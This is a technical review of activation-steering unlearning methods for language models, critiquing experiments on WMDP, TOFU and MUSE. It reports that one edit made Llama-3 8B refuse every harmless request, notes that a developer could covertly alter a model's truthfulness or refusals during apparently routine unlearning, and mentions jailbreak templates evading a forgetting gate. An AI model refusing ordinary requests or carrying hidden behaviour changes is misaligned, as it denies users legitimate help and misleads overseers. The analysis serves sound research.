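RAd's forget term reaches zero when training has moved every forget activation a distance of exactly c along r. RAb's target depends on the activation's existing component along r, so its c is a multiplier rather than a distance. Dang and colleagues define the activation as the layer-7 MLP's output, averaged over a text's tokens.

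They set α_f to 1 throughout. In the layer-7 experiments on WMDP, they used α_r = 1,200 and values of c from 14 to 24 for RAd on every model except Qwen2.5-7B. They mostly used α_r = 20 for RAb, which penalises movement on retain texts 60 times less. The two methods therefore differ in retain weight as well as target, and RAb's lower weight may explain some of its side effects.

### What the RAb coefficient does

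The component of RAb's target along r is:

(1 − c)(x₀·r)

With c = 1 this is zero, which is ordinary ablation. But apart from some runs on maths problems, the experiments at layer 7 on WMDP used values of c from 40 to 120. Take the activation (2, 1, 2) from the earlier worked example, whose component along r = (0, 0.6, 0.8) is 2.2. With c = 50, the target's component is:

2.2 − 50 × 2.2 = −107.8

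The target is (2, −65, −86). The component along r has changed sign and become 49 times as large, while the rest of the activation still has a length of about 2. Directional ablation removes the component along r, but RAb at this setting makes it almost all of the activation, so "amplified reversal" would be a more accurate name.

The large coefficient also undermines the random-vector control. In 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of its length, so ablating that direction barely changes the activation. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that ablating random directions at every layer of Pythia-2.8B changed its accuracy at classifying sentiment by less than 1%, while ablating the sentiment direction cut its accuracy to 62%.

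With c = 120, however, RAb's target for a random direction is almost two activation lengths away from the original activation. Dang and colleagues argue that RAb with a random vector is unlikely to unlearn because it removes components unrelated to any concept, but their results suggest that the size of the shift matters more than whether the direction represents a concept. Assuming each random control used the same coefficient as the concept vector it accompanied, Zephyr-7B's WMDP score after random RAb fell from 52.1% at c = 40 to 47.9% at 68, 43.8% at 90 and 37.7% at 120.

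A second problem is that RAb cannot distinguish a direction from its opposite. Replacing r with −r gives:

(x₀·(−r))(−r) = (x₀·r)r

The two minus signs cancel, so the target stays the same. "Subtract the positive direction" and "subtract the negative direction" are the same instruction.

Dang and colleagues nevertheless report that RAb with a positive-to-negative vector increased positive sentiment, and that RAb with the reversed vector increased negative sentiment. They used the same coefficient for both. The two Zephyr-7B models have identical MMLU and WMDP scores, and the two Mistral-7B models differ by at most 0.2 points. In each pair, they tested one model only on negative sentences from film reviews and the other only on positive ones.

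If each pair is one edit, the results for positive and negative sentences should be considered together. After RAb, the share of positive sentences that Zephyr-7B labelled positive fell from 91.6% to 66.6%, while the share of negative sentences it labelled positive rose from 13.3% to 53.2%. For Mistral-7B, the first figure fell from 89.8% to 39.8% and the second rose from 3.7% to 26.9%. Both models lost most of their ability to tell the two kinds of sentence apart, as they would if sentiment had been removed, and neither became reliably more positive or more negative. So RAb has an effect like ablation on this test, even though its target is very different.

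### Why the behaviour changes on other texts

Neither of the two terms in RAd's loss rewards a change in behaviour outside the forget set. Any side effect on film reviews or quiz questions therefore means that the edit has spread beyond the hazardous texts it was meant for.

This spread is likely because the retain set consists of Wikipedia articles, and training removes the added vector only where it appears on those articles. A chat request or a multiple-choice question resembles neither a virology paper nor an encyclopedia entry, so it may activate some of the units that now add r.

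*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) gives a related reason. It suggests that when models generalise broadly from narrow fine-tuning, the fine-tuning often amounts to learning one steering vector. Directly training such a vector produced similar behaviour in several tasks. In RAd, the experimenter chooses the vector in advance, and the MLPs may reach the target most easily by adding that vector to a wide range of inputs. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that unlearning one behaviour in a narrow area also changed models' behaviour in other areas, and that adding retain data from the affected areas largely reversed the change.

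On this account, RAd is run-time steering applied at full strength to forget texts, at partial strength to many other texts and at close to zero strength to Wikipedia. Dang and colleagues could test this by measuring how far activations on the side tasks moved along r, but they report the similarity of old and new activations only for WMDP.

### Results with a random vector as the control

For each behaviour, Dang and colleagues trained one RAd model with the concept vector and another with a fixed random vector. The table shows some of the results as percentages. The TruthfulQA figures are averages of two multiple-choice scores.

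| What the test measures | Model | Original | Random vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing true answers (TruthfulQA) | Zephyr-7B | 47.0 | 47.2 | 53.6 |
| | Mistral-7B | 35.4 | 35.8 | 42.0 |
| Labelling negative sentences positive (SST2) | Zephyr-7B | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 |
| | Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 5.6 | 32.5 |
| Labelling positive sentences negative (SST2) | Zephyr-7B | 4.3 | 1.8 | 26.5 |
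| | Mistral-7B | 10.2 | 0.7 | 62.8 |
| Choosing the stereotype (StereoSet) | Zephyr-7B | 52.7 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| | Mistral-7B | 60.8 | 46.8 | 36.6 |
| Using Vietnamese in a reply | Zephyr-7B | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Naming a country's capital without instructions | Zephyr-7B | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |
| | Mistral-7B | 11.9 | 7.7 | 70.4 |
| Solving maths problems without examples (GSM8K) | Zephyr-7B | 15.8 | 15.1 | 17.0 |
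| | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 | 6.8 | 47.2 |
| Refusing harmless requests (Alpaca) | Zephyr-7B | 8.6 | 9.6 | 37.5 |
| | Llama-3 8B | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |

The concept vector moves the score in the intended direction in every row, usually much further than the random vector does. That is good evidence that the choice of target matters. Several individual results need a closer look.

### Truthfulness

The *TruthfulQA* benchmark (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses questions that test whether a model avoids falsehoods it has learned from imitating human text.

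With the truth vector, the multiple-choice scores rose by an average of 6.6 points in both models, and the random vector had almost no effect. The results for written answers are less convincing. Mistral-7B's average over four measures of word overlap with reference answers rose by 12.7 points with the truth vector and by less than 1 with the random one. But Zephyr-7B's average rose by 5.3 points with the truth vector and 2.0 with the random one, and RAb with a random vector raised it by 4.1. On BLEU, one of the four measures, both random controls beat the truth vector.

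It is also unclear how much of the "truth" direction is about truth. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of TruthfulQA, reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. True answers are also slightly longer and more hedged. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on a multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. A probe trained to separate true answers from false ones could pick up these differences in style. Steering a model along the resulting direction would then raise its score on other TruthfulQA questions, because their answers differ in the same ways. Testing the steered models on a different truthfulness benchmark would help settle this.

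Damaging a model can raise its TruthfulQA score too. As part of the MUSE benchmark, Dang and colleagues also ran RAb with a random vector on a model trained on the Harry Potter books. The model's score for knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 67.7 to 2.1, but its score on the version of TruthfulQA that allows several true answers rose from 34.3% to 52.2%. This version measures how much of its probability a model gives to true answers. A broken model that spreads its probability evenly would score about 50%, which is higher than the score of a working model that favors popular misconceptions.

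This cannot explain RAd's result on Zephyr-7B, which started at 55.0% on the same test and rose to 62.3%. Its score on the single-answer test also rose, from 39.0% to 44.9%. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's creators, that test pairs one correct answer with four or five wrong ones, so guessing would score no more than about 20%. The truth vector seems to have changed which answers Zephyr-7B selects, though the reason could be either their truth or their style.

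### Sentiment and bias

The sentiment test measures how a model labels sentences from film reviews. It doesn't measure whether the model's own writing becomes more cheerful.

After RAd toward positive sentiment, Zephyr-7B labelled 44.9% of negative sentences as positive and 43.9% as negative. A model that could no longer distinguish positive from negative sentences would also produce a nearly even split. Ruling this out would require the same model's labels for positive sentences, but Dang and colleagues report results only for negative ones.

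Mistral-7B gives better evidence. After RAd toward negative sentiment, it got 62.8% of positive sentences wrong and only 36.0% right. If the model were merely confused, it would not be wrong so much more often than right.

The control for this run is useless, however, because 93.2% of Mistral-7B's answers with a random vector were neither "positive" nor "negative". The 0.7% in the table therefore doesn't show that the random model was accurate. In the run toward positive sentiment, Mistral-7B's random control gave only 0.5% invalid answers, although the coefficients for the two concept vectors were almost the same (16 and 17). Evidently, random vectors or training runs can differ greatly in how much they damage the model. One random vector per experiment is therefore a weak control, and Dang and colleagues report repeated runs only for truthfulness.

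In StereoSet, a model completes a sentence with a stereotype, an anti-stereotype or an unrelated word. The concept vector reduced Mistral-7B's choice of stereotypes by 24.2 points, but the random vector reduced it by 14.0. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore doesn't depend on the bias direction. There is no obvious reason why a random vector would make a model less prejudiced, so it may have changed how Mistral-7B answers multiple-choice questions in general. In Zephyr-7B, the random vector had no such effect, but the concept vector's effect was only 5 points.

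RAb also reduced stereotypes, but mostly by making the models choose unrelated words, which does not make them fairer. An example, adapted from the paper, is calling Afghanistan "a frame country". Mistral-7B's stereotype rate fell by 18.3 points, while its choice of unrelated words rose by 13.2 points, from 7.8% to 21.0%. In Zephyr-7B, unrelated words accounted for 5.3 points of the 7.1-point drop.

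### Language and simple tasks

The language results are among the clearest. Dang and colleagues gave Zephyr-7B unfinished English sentences, without asking it to change language, and ran language-detection software on its replies. With RAd, 62% of replies contained Vietnamese when the target was a Vietnamese vector, and 50% contained Japanese when it was a Japanese vector. Both rates started at zero and stayed there with a random vector.

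The share of replies in which the software detected French rose from 22% to 51%, and the share for Spanish rose from 22% to 67%. The 22% figures are for the original model's replies to plain English prompts, so the software probably makes a fair number of mistakes between related languages. The test also counts a reply if the language appears anywhere in it, and 53% of the Vietnamese model's replies still contained English.

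RAb had the opposite effect. When asked to reply in Vietnamese, the original model did so 89% of the time and the RAb model 3% of the time. But Dang and colleagues tested the random RAb model only on prompts that didn't ask for another language, so that control can't show whether a random vector would also have stopped the model from following the request.

Another set of tests used prompts that give an input but don't name the task, such as "Japan" followed by "Label:", where the correct answer is "Tokyo". To find a vector for this task, the researchers trained a probe to separate these prompts from ones that say "Capital:" instead of "Label:". Adding the vector with RAd raised Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 24.6% to 69.0%.

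The model didn't learn any capitals from this, since it already scored 91.5% when the prompt said what to do. The vector seems to replace part of the instruction. Vectors for three other tasks had smaller effects. Zephyr-7B's score rose from 6.1% to 39.0% on antonyms, from 1.8% to 27.2% on past tenses and from 12.7% to 43.5% on the languages that people speak. Mistral-7B's score on the last task rose only from 0 to 7.8%.

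In Dang and colleagues' table, the capitals vector lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on antonyms from 6.1% to 0, which doesn't support their claim that it left unrelated tasks unaffected. The other vectors had a clearer effect on the capitals task, where accuracy fell from 24.6% to 8.4% with the antonyms vector, 2.1% with the past-tense vector and 0.7% with the languages vector. Some of this drop is general disruption, because the random vector also lowered accuracy, to 11.2%. The two lowest scores suggest that those vectors also interfere in a more specific way. If a vector acts like an instruction to give the past tense, a model that follows it will have trouble naming a country's capital.

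### Maths problems

GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B solves 10.1% of them when the prompt contains only the problem, and 81.8% when it also includes five worked examples. A RAd model trained with a vector for "this prompt has five examples" solved 47.2% with no examples in the prompt. A vector for the prompt "Let's think step by step" raised the score from 10.1% to 21.5%.

As with the capitals, the model already had the ability. Much of the gain may come from writing answers in the format that the examples would have shown. Still, the five-example vector also raised the score on GSM-Plus, a harder variant not used to find the vector, from 10.8% to 34.6%.

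This is the most striking gain in ability, but it is poor evidence for the full hypothesis because the model still scored 41.6% on WMDP, so it had not unlearned very much. For Qwen2.5-7B, Dang and colleagues also set c to 60 and the retain weight α_r to 1 instead of 1,200, so training did little to keep a very large shift from affecting other texts. Zephyr-7B, with the usual retain weight and c = 14, did forget, but the share of problems it solved rose by only 1.2 points. The settings may not be the only reason for the difference, since Qwen2.5-7B also gains far more than Zephyr-7B from seeing real examples. The pattern still fits the idea that side effects come from the edit spreading to other texts, because a weaker retain term lets it spread further.

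With the five-example vector, RAb lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 81.8% to 1.4% even when the prompt included the examples. The random control again used a different prompt, this time without examples, so it doesn't show how much of the drop is specific to the vector.

### Refusal

The largest effect was on refusal. Before RAd, Llama-3 8B refused 3.8% of harmless requests from Alpaca. After RAd with a refusal vector it refused all of them, while with a random vector it refused 4.8%. RAb with the same kind of vector made models less likely to refuse. The scoring again only detects stock phrases, so it may count a few answers that aren't refusals, but that could hardly account for a rise of 96 points.

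The model that refuses everything still scores 62.5% on MMLU, compared with 63.8% before training, because MMLU doesn't require the model to write a reply. Someone who checked only WMDP and MMLU would conclude that the unlearning had gone well, even though the model would be useless as an assistant.

The choice of target vector therefore affects safety, because a developer could change how truthful a model is, or how readily it refuses, during what looks like routine unlearning. Dang and colleagues call their methods dual-use and recommend that developers document and review the forget set, the retain set and the target concept before releasing a model. Reviewers would also have to test the model's behaviour, because the usual test scores would not reveal a badly chosen target.

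### Giving RMU the truth vector

If the hypothesis holds for representation misdirection in general, it should also hold for RMU. Dang and colleagues replaced RMU's random vector with the truth vector and compared the changes in TruthfulQA scores, shown here in points relative to the original model.

| | Zephyr-7B, written | Zephyr-7B, choice | Mistral-7B, written | Mistral-7B, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
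| RMU, random vector | +2.1 | −0.8 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| RMU, truth vector | +3.5 | +0.8 | +7.1 | +3.4 |
| RAd, random vector | +2.0 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| RAd, truth vector | +5.3 | +6.6 | +12.7 | +6.6 |

The truth vector does better than the random one in every column, so the effect isn't unique to RAd. But the effect is much smaller with RMU, and on Zephyr-7B the difference is at most about 1.5 points, which could easily be noise.

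The methods' different targets may explain this. RMU's target leaves out the original activation, so training has to erase that activation as well as add the vector. If this edit spreads to other texts, the erasure spreads too and may do damage that hides some of the benefit. RAd's edit is closer to pure steering when it spreads.

Dang and colleagues also used different coefficients for the two methods, with c = 6.5 for RMU and c = 14 (Zephyr-7B) or 19 (Mistral-7B) for RAd. A fair comparison would vary c for both methods and compare models that had forgotten equally well.

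### Teaching a model to admit what it has forgotten

RMU often leaves a model incoherent when someone asks about the forgotten subject, and a meaningful target seems to help. Dang and colleagues had another language model judge answers to WMDP questions, and RAd models with a concept vector often wrote more grammatical text than those with a random vector. On MMLU questions, the concept vector made the writing worse. They told the judge to ignore whether the answers were true. A fluent false answer about a drug or a virus may do more harm than gibberish.

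Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, wanted unlearned models to admit their ignorance instead. They put about 1,200 WMDP biology questions to Zephyr-7B without answer options. After RMU, the model declined to answer or expressed uncertainty on only 1.36% of them. Their method, ReVa (Refusal-Vector Alignment), adds a second round of training:

1. Unlearn the hazardous material with RMU.
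2. Ask the unlearned model 20 questions it cannot possibly answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain, and instruct it to admit when it doesn't know.
3. Record the activation at the last token before each reply, and average over the 20 questions.
4. Train for up to 150 more steps with RMU's loss, using 0.8 times this average as the target for forget texts. Layer 18 worked best of the four that they compared.

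ReVa doesn't subtract the average activation on answerable questions, so this target includes everything the 20 prompts have in common, such as the chat format and the long instruction to be honest. That means it isn't a concept vector in the usual sense.

ReVa raised the refusal rate on the forgotten material from 1.36% to 60.86%. Gu and colleagues then asked the model whether it was really sure that it didn't know. It refused at first and stood by its refusal on 45.42% of all the questions. Training the RMU model to write "I don't know" gave a slightly higher initial rate, 63.41%, but the rate after the follow-up was only 26.17%. The follow-up is a yes-or-no question, and "yes" counts as consistent, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked would score well. In a longer test with reworded questions, however, ReVa's refusal rate fell from 63.98% in the first round to 25.49%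 in the fifth.

The multiple-choice results suggest that the model has learned a way of replying more than an ability to identify what it has lost. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the ReVa model chose it only 7.18% of the time, slightly less often than the model trained with RMU alone. They acknowledge this weakness.

ReVa also depends on RMU having done the forgetting first. When ReVa was applied directly to the original Zephyr-7B at layer 18, the model refused only 2.43% of questions and kept all its measured biology knowledge. Gu and colleagues conclude that aligning a model with refusal before disrupting its knowledge leads only to superficial refusal, but in this experiment the model hardly refused at all. A simpler explanation is that the training barely moved the activations. The target is about as long as an ordinary activation, and RMU also worked poorly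 at later layers when its target wasn't longer than the activations it had to replace. Running RMU first makes the activations on forget texts much more alike, so ReVa may then be able to move them all to the new target with nearly the same shift.

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, also treats forgetting and refusing as separate problems. Its method, FASD, uses a loss with two parts. The first suppresses the answer to be forgotten, and the second trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has been told to act ignorant. The second part leaves out the answer, so the model can't reduce it just by hiding the answer behind a refusal.

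After RAd, Llama-3 8B's refusals spread to everything else, but ReVa's did not. On a large set of general-knowledge questions, the ReVa model gave 1,592 correct answers, compared with 1,591 for the original, so a refusal target evidently doesn't have to make a model refuse everything. It is hard to say which difference from RAd prevented the spread, because ReVa uses a different layer, a different target and a much smaller coefficient. Gu and colleagues also did not test the model on everyday requests like those in Alpaca.

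## Confining the edit to the material to be forgotten

RAd's refusals could spread to harmless requests because the only constraint on the edit was a penalty for changing how the model processes Wikipedia text. Other researchers confine the edit more tightly. Some train on retain questions that closely resemble the forget questions. Others use a gate to check whether the input concerns the unwanted material, so the gate's accuracy limits how selective the edit can be.

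### How TOFU and MUSE score forgetting

Researchers test most of these methods on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Its three tasks, forget01, forget05 and forget10, require a model to forget 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. A model learns about these authors only through fine-tuning, so researchers can produce the ideal comparison with little compute by fine-tuning another copy of the original model on only the remaining authors.

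TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the truth ratios of the two models. The truth ratio for a question is roughly the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a true one, so it rises as the true answer becomes less likely relative to the false ones. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two distributions of truth ratios. A p-value above 0.05 counts as success.

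A p-value is an awkward score for ranking methods. A high p-value only means that the test found no clear difference, so a gap between 0.96 and 0.99 means almost nothing. Scores on different tasks also aren't comparable, because differences are easier to find with the 400 questions of forget10 than with the 40 of forget01.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores. The probability of the correct answer, the word overlap with it (ROUGE-L) and the truth ratio are each measured for the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

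MUSE uses real news articles and books. It tests models with questions about the forget and retain texts. It also reports PrivLeak, a score based on membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data. A score of zero matches a model retrained without the forget texts. Scores near −100 mean that the forget texts still stand out as training data, and scores far above zero mean that the model assigns them unusually low probabilities.

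### Training a single matrix

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, train a model so that forget questions land where it already says it can't answer. They first collect reference prompts that produce such replies. These are either harmful requests or 200 questions about invented things, such as imaginary countries and creatures. Let m_ref be the average activation on the reference prompts and m_f the average on the forget questions. Then:

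u = m_ref − m_f

L_forget = average over forget texts of ‖x − (x₀ + u)‖

A second term penalises any movement of the activations on retain texts. The combined loss is nearly the same as RAd's, except that the vector's length comes from the data and the distance isn't squared. Adding u moves the average forget activation exactly onto m_ref, while each question keeps its own offset from that average. That may be why the replies still fit the question. When asked for the date of a contract between two invented companies, the LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date and named both companies. A model trained with DPO replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking.

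In its basic form, LUNAR changes only the last matrix of one MLP, called the down-projection. Everything before that matrix is frozen, so the vectors entering it stay the same throughout training. If the errors are squared, finding the best weights is then ordinary linear regression, which has an exact solution:

W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀA

The rows of H are the matrix's input vectors on forget and retain texts, the rows of A are the desired outputs, and λ is a small constant. Shen and colleagues still use gradient descent, because the inverse takes a lot of computation for a matrix this large.

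The regression view also shows a limit on how selective the edit can be. If the input for a forget question is a weighted sum of retain inputs, no matrix can change the output for that question without also changing the output for at least one retain input.

Shen and colleagues choose the layer by looking for replies that resemble "I don't have access to this information" and don't mention harm or ethics. They avoid such mentions because the target comes partly from harmful requests, and a model shouldn't call a question about a contract dangerous.

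Their main test is PISTOL, a benchmark of made-up contracts. They combine the word overlap with the true answers on forget questions, F, and on retain questions, R, into one score, for which lower is better:

deviation = 100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²)

LUNAR scored between 5.9 and 7.8 on three models, while DPO, the best of the older methods, scored between 22.8 and 24.6. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, LUNAR and DPO were almost equal, at 14.9 and 15.2.

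The deviation score favours refusals because it is best when answers to the forgotten questions have no overlap with the true answers. Models retrained without the forgotten contracts scored between 26.1 and 34.1, because they make up answers that partly match the true ones. LUNAR's lead is good evidence that it refuses the right questions, but it doesn't show that the model resembles one that never saw the data. On MUSE-News, Zhai and colleagues measured a PrivLeak of −99.8 for LUNAR, about the same as for the original model, so the articles were still detectable as training data.

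### Clamping features when they fire

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + …

Each feature has a direction d_j and a number f_j that measures how active it is. Training keeps most of these numbers at or near zero, so only a few features contribute much to any one activation. Many features track a recognisable topic or style, and a person or a language model can label them from the texts on which they are most active.

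In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features at layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B. They counted how often each feature was active on hazardous biology papers and on ordinary ones. They discarded features active on more than about one in 10,000 tokens of ordinary biology, then kept the few most often active on the hazardous papers.

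An earlier method by Farrell, Lau and Conmy, called clamping, set each chosen feature to a negative value c whenever it was above zero. This changes the activation by (c − f_j)·d_j, where f_j is the feature's value and d_j is its direction. If f_j is 2 and c is −300, the activation moves 302 units against d_j. Clamping is therefore a form of activation addition that applies only at tokens where the feature is active.

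The gate was too sensitive, however, because feature activations are rarely exactly zero, so Khoriaty and colleagues raised the threshold slightly. Their second version, called Refusal Clamp, checks ten selected features and, if any passes the threshold, sets a different feature, labelled as refusal, to −500.

Despite its name, Refusal Clamp subtracts the refusal direction, because it clamps the refusal feature to a negative value. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked the clamped model with an optimised prompt, it wrote gibberish. Refusal Clamp therefore probably works much as RMU does, by overwhelming the rest of the activation. Clamping an unrelated feature to −500 would test whether the choice of feature matters.

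Refusal Clamp brought WMDP biology accuracy close to chance while lowering accuracy on general questions by 3.6 points. But those questions came from only four MMLU subjects: history, geography, human aging and computer science. A gate designed to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology most needs to be tested on ordinary biology.

### Checking whether a question is in scope

The gate can also be a separate program. Turani and colleagues use a small language encoder to convert every forget text into a vector, then group similar texts. For each group they store the average vector and a steering vector. The encoder also converts each incoming question, and the model runs unedited unless the question's cosine similarity with at least one group is 0.55 or more.

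If several groups pass, the method averages their steering vectors to get p. It then removes the part of p that lies along m_r, the average activation on retain texts:

v = p − (p·m_r / ‖m_r‖²)·m_r

The method rescales v to about the length of a typical activation, then subtracts α·v from the activation. The edit is quite small. With α = 0.2 and v perpendicular to the activation, it turns the activation by about 11 degrees.

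On TOFU's forget01 task, this gave a forget quality of 0.77 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.92 for the 3B model. On forget05, which has more questions to forget, the 1B model scored 0.0014 and failed the test it had passed on forget01.

The gate is also easy to update. Turani and colleagues split forget05 into ten successive requests, regrouping the forget texts each time, and the results stayed the same to two decimal places. By the tenth request, eight of the 16 runs with gradient-based methods had an overall score of zero.

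A gate could also trigger an instruction to refuse. Turani and colleagues tested this by keeping the gate but replacing steering with such an instruction in the prompt. The instruction scored 0.13 on forgetting and steering scored 0.68 (higher is better). They conclude that refusal only withholds an answer, while steering changes the answer's probability. The gap is partly due to their forgetting score, which is based on the probability of the true answer. But replies under the instruction also had a word overlap of 0.80 with the true answers, compared with 0.50 under steering, so the 1B model evidently often failed to follow the instruction. A larger model might follow it better.

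Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, do use refusal as the edit. In their method, ARIA, a simple classifier reads sparse-autoencoder features as the model writes. When the classifier fires, the reply becomes "I don't know." They prove two bounds:

average leakage on forget texts ≤ ε_f × the largest possible leakage

average damage on retain texts ≤ ε_r × the largest possible damage

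Here ε_f is the share of forget cases that the classifier misses, and ε_r is the share of retain cases on which it fires by mistake. The first bound assumes that the edit itself leaks nothing. The bounds follow almost directly from the definitions, but they apply to any gate that leaves the model unchanged when it doesn't fire, and they show where to look for failures. For example, Turani and colleagues' gate fired on 86% of TOFU's forget questions and 1% of unrelated inputs, so the original model answered the other 14% of forget questions. When the researchers wrapped the questions in standard jailbreak templates, the gate fired on only 74%.

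ARIA's results varied with the material to be forgotten. It brought accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions to zero, which is below chance because "I don't know" is never scored as correct. On TOFU, the word overlap with the forgotten answers fell only from 37.1% to 28.6%, and forget quality was 0.0001. A refusal shares few words with a true answer, so the classifier probably missed many questions or fired only after the model had given part of the answer. TOFU's fictional authors are harder to tell apart from one another than cybersecurity is from general knowledge.

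Writing style caused some of ARIA's mistakes on retain texts. One feature the classifier used was active on assertive openings such as "The correct command", which were common in the forget data but have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

Gated steering can also reveal which texts a company wanted to remove. Before unlearning, membership-inference attacks on Turani and colleagues' model identified the forget texts almost perfectly, scoring near 1, where 0.5 is chance. After unlearning, four of the five attacks scored about 0.25. That is worse than chance, so an attacker who knows about the defence can reverse every guess and score about 0.75.

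### Turning the gate into linear algebra

Nullify, which Zhai and colleagues published in October 2026, calculates a matrix M instead of using a separate classifier. M turns the activation on a question about the material to be forgotten into a steering vector, and the activation on a question about material to be retained into a vector close to zero.

The first step is to find the forget direction. For each forget question, Zhai and colleagues run the model once with the memorised answer appended and once with a phrase like "I don't know". They record the activation at the last token each time and subtract the averages:

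r = m_answer − m_idk

This vector points from not knowing toward answering, so Nullify multiplies it by a negative coefficient, usually α = −2, to push the activation away from the memorised answer.

Let h be the activation at the last token of the user's prompt. The edit adds the same correction to every token t of the prompt:

x_t′ = x_t + α·M·h

In Llama-2-7B, Nullify applies its edit at ten layers between 8 and 19, and only while the model reads the prompt. The reply needs no separate edit because its tokens attend to the prompt's edited activations.

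The next step protects the retained questions. Zhai and colleagues put the activations h from many retained questions into the columns of a matrix H_k, and calculate the eigenvectors of H_k·H_kᵀ. These are directions at right angles to one another, and each one's eigenvalue measures how much the retained activations extend along it. They keep the 75% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix V, and form the projector:

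P = V·Vᵀ

Multiplying an activation h by the matrix P removes the part of h along the 25% of directions that retained questions use most, so little should remain of an activation from a retained question. This is called null-space projection, because the null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it sends to zero.

Finally, they set M = ΔP and choose Δ to minimise:

‖ΔP·H_f − R‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

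The columns of H_f are the activations on the forget questions, and every column of R is r. The first term is small when M sends each forget activation to r. The second, called a ridge penalty, keeps the entries of M small. The solution is:

Δ = R·H_fᵀ·P·(P·H_f·H_fᵀ·P + λP)⁺

The symbol ⁺ means the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that also works for matrices that don't have one.

M is simpler than it looks. Since every column of R is the same vector, M can be written as r·wᵀ for some vector w, and the edit becomes:

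x_t′ = x_t + α·(w·h)·r

The score w·h comes from a linear classifier and should be near one for forget questions and near zero for retained ones. Nullify is therefore activation addition with w·h as a soft gate. It also resembles directional ablation, but it measures the activation along w and moves it along r, whereas ablation uses the same direction for both.

For example, suppose that all the retained activations lie along (1, 0), so P keeps only the second entry of a vector. Let the only forget question have h = (3, 2), and let λ = 1. Then Ph = (0, 2), and:

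w = Ph / (‖Ph‖² + λ) = (0, 2) / 5 = (0, 0.4)

The forget question has a score of 3 × 0 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so with α = −2 it moves by −1.6r. A retained question at (5, 0) has a score of zero and doesn't move. But a harmless question outside the sample, at (5, 0.5), has a score of 0.2 and moves by −0.4r.

The projector limits which activations trigger the edit but not where the edit moves them, because r itself is never projected. If a retained question scores above zero by mistake, the edit moves its activation toward "I don't know", just as it would for a question meant to be forgotten.

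*MLLMEraser* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same projector and ridge solution on models that handle images as well as text. It took its direction from the difference between harmful prompts the model refused and jailbreak prompts, paired with altered images, that the model answered. In Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, steering every input reduced accuracy on retained questions from 66.2% to 13.3%, while the gated version kept it at 65.9%.

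### What Nullify achieves and costs

Zhai and colleagues compared Nullify with other methods on Llama-2-7B-chat. Many of the scores for the older methods come from Fan and colleagues. The table gives forget quality and utility on two TOFU tasks, and time and GPU memory for forget05.

| Method | Quality, forget05 | Utility, forget05 | Quality, forget10 | Utility, forget10 | Minutes | Memory (GB) |
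|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | about 300 | about 79 |
| Gradient ascent | <0.01 | 0.00 | <0.01 | 0.00 | 14.5 | 79 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | <0.01 | 0.56 | <0.01 | 0.54 | 13.5 | 79 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 58.2 | 79 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 27.4 | 79 |
| LUNAR | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 6.3 | 16 |
| Nullify | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 5.2 | 14 |

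NPO, SimNPO, LUNAR and Nullify all pass the 0.05 threshold on both tasks, so the differences in their forget quality matter little. Nullify's advantages are that it matches the utility of retraining on both tasks and needs less compute.

The utility score can understate damage to retained knowledge. On forget05, the average probability of the correct answer for retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Utility is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on its lowest entries, so small gains on questions about real authors made up for the loss. In Qwen3-8B, word overlap with the correct answers about retained authors fell from 0.999 to 0.801, while utility fell only from 0.603 to 0.574.

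Nullify took 5.2 minutes, with 3.2 spent calculating the matrices and about two running the evaluation at one strength. Full fine-tuning took between 13 and 58 minutes, depending mostly on how many passes each method made through the data. Gradient ascent used five passes and NPO used 20, at two to three minutes per pass. Nullify is faster mainly because it needs no repeated passes. Its memory saving is more fundamental, since it never stores gradients for billions of weights.

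Nullify also did well on MUSE-News. It lowered the model's score on questions about the forget articles from 0.63 to 0.27, compared with 0.33 for a retrained model, and lowered the score on the retain articles only from 0.54 to 0.51. Its PrivLeak score was −5.18, compared with 108.91 for NPO and 72.93 for SimNPO. Another method, which subtracts a fine-tuning update from the weights, scored −100. The original model scored −98.71, so this method had hardly removed anything, although Zhai and colleagues describe its result as overcorrection.

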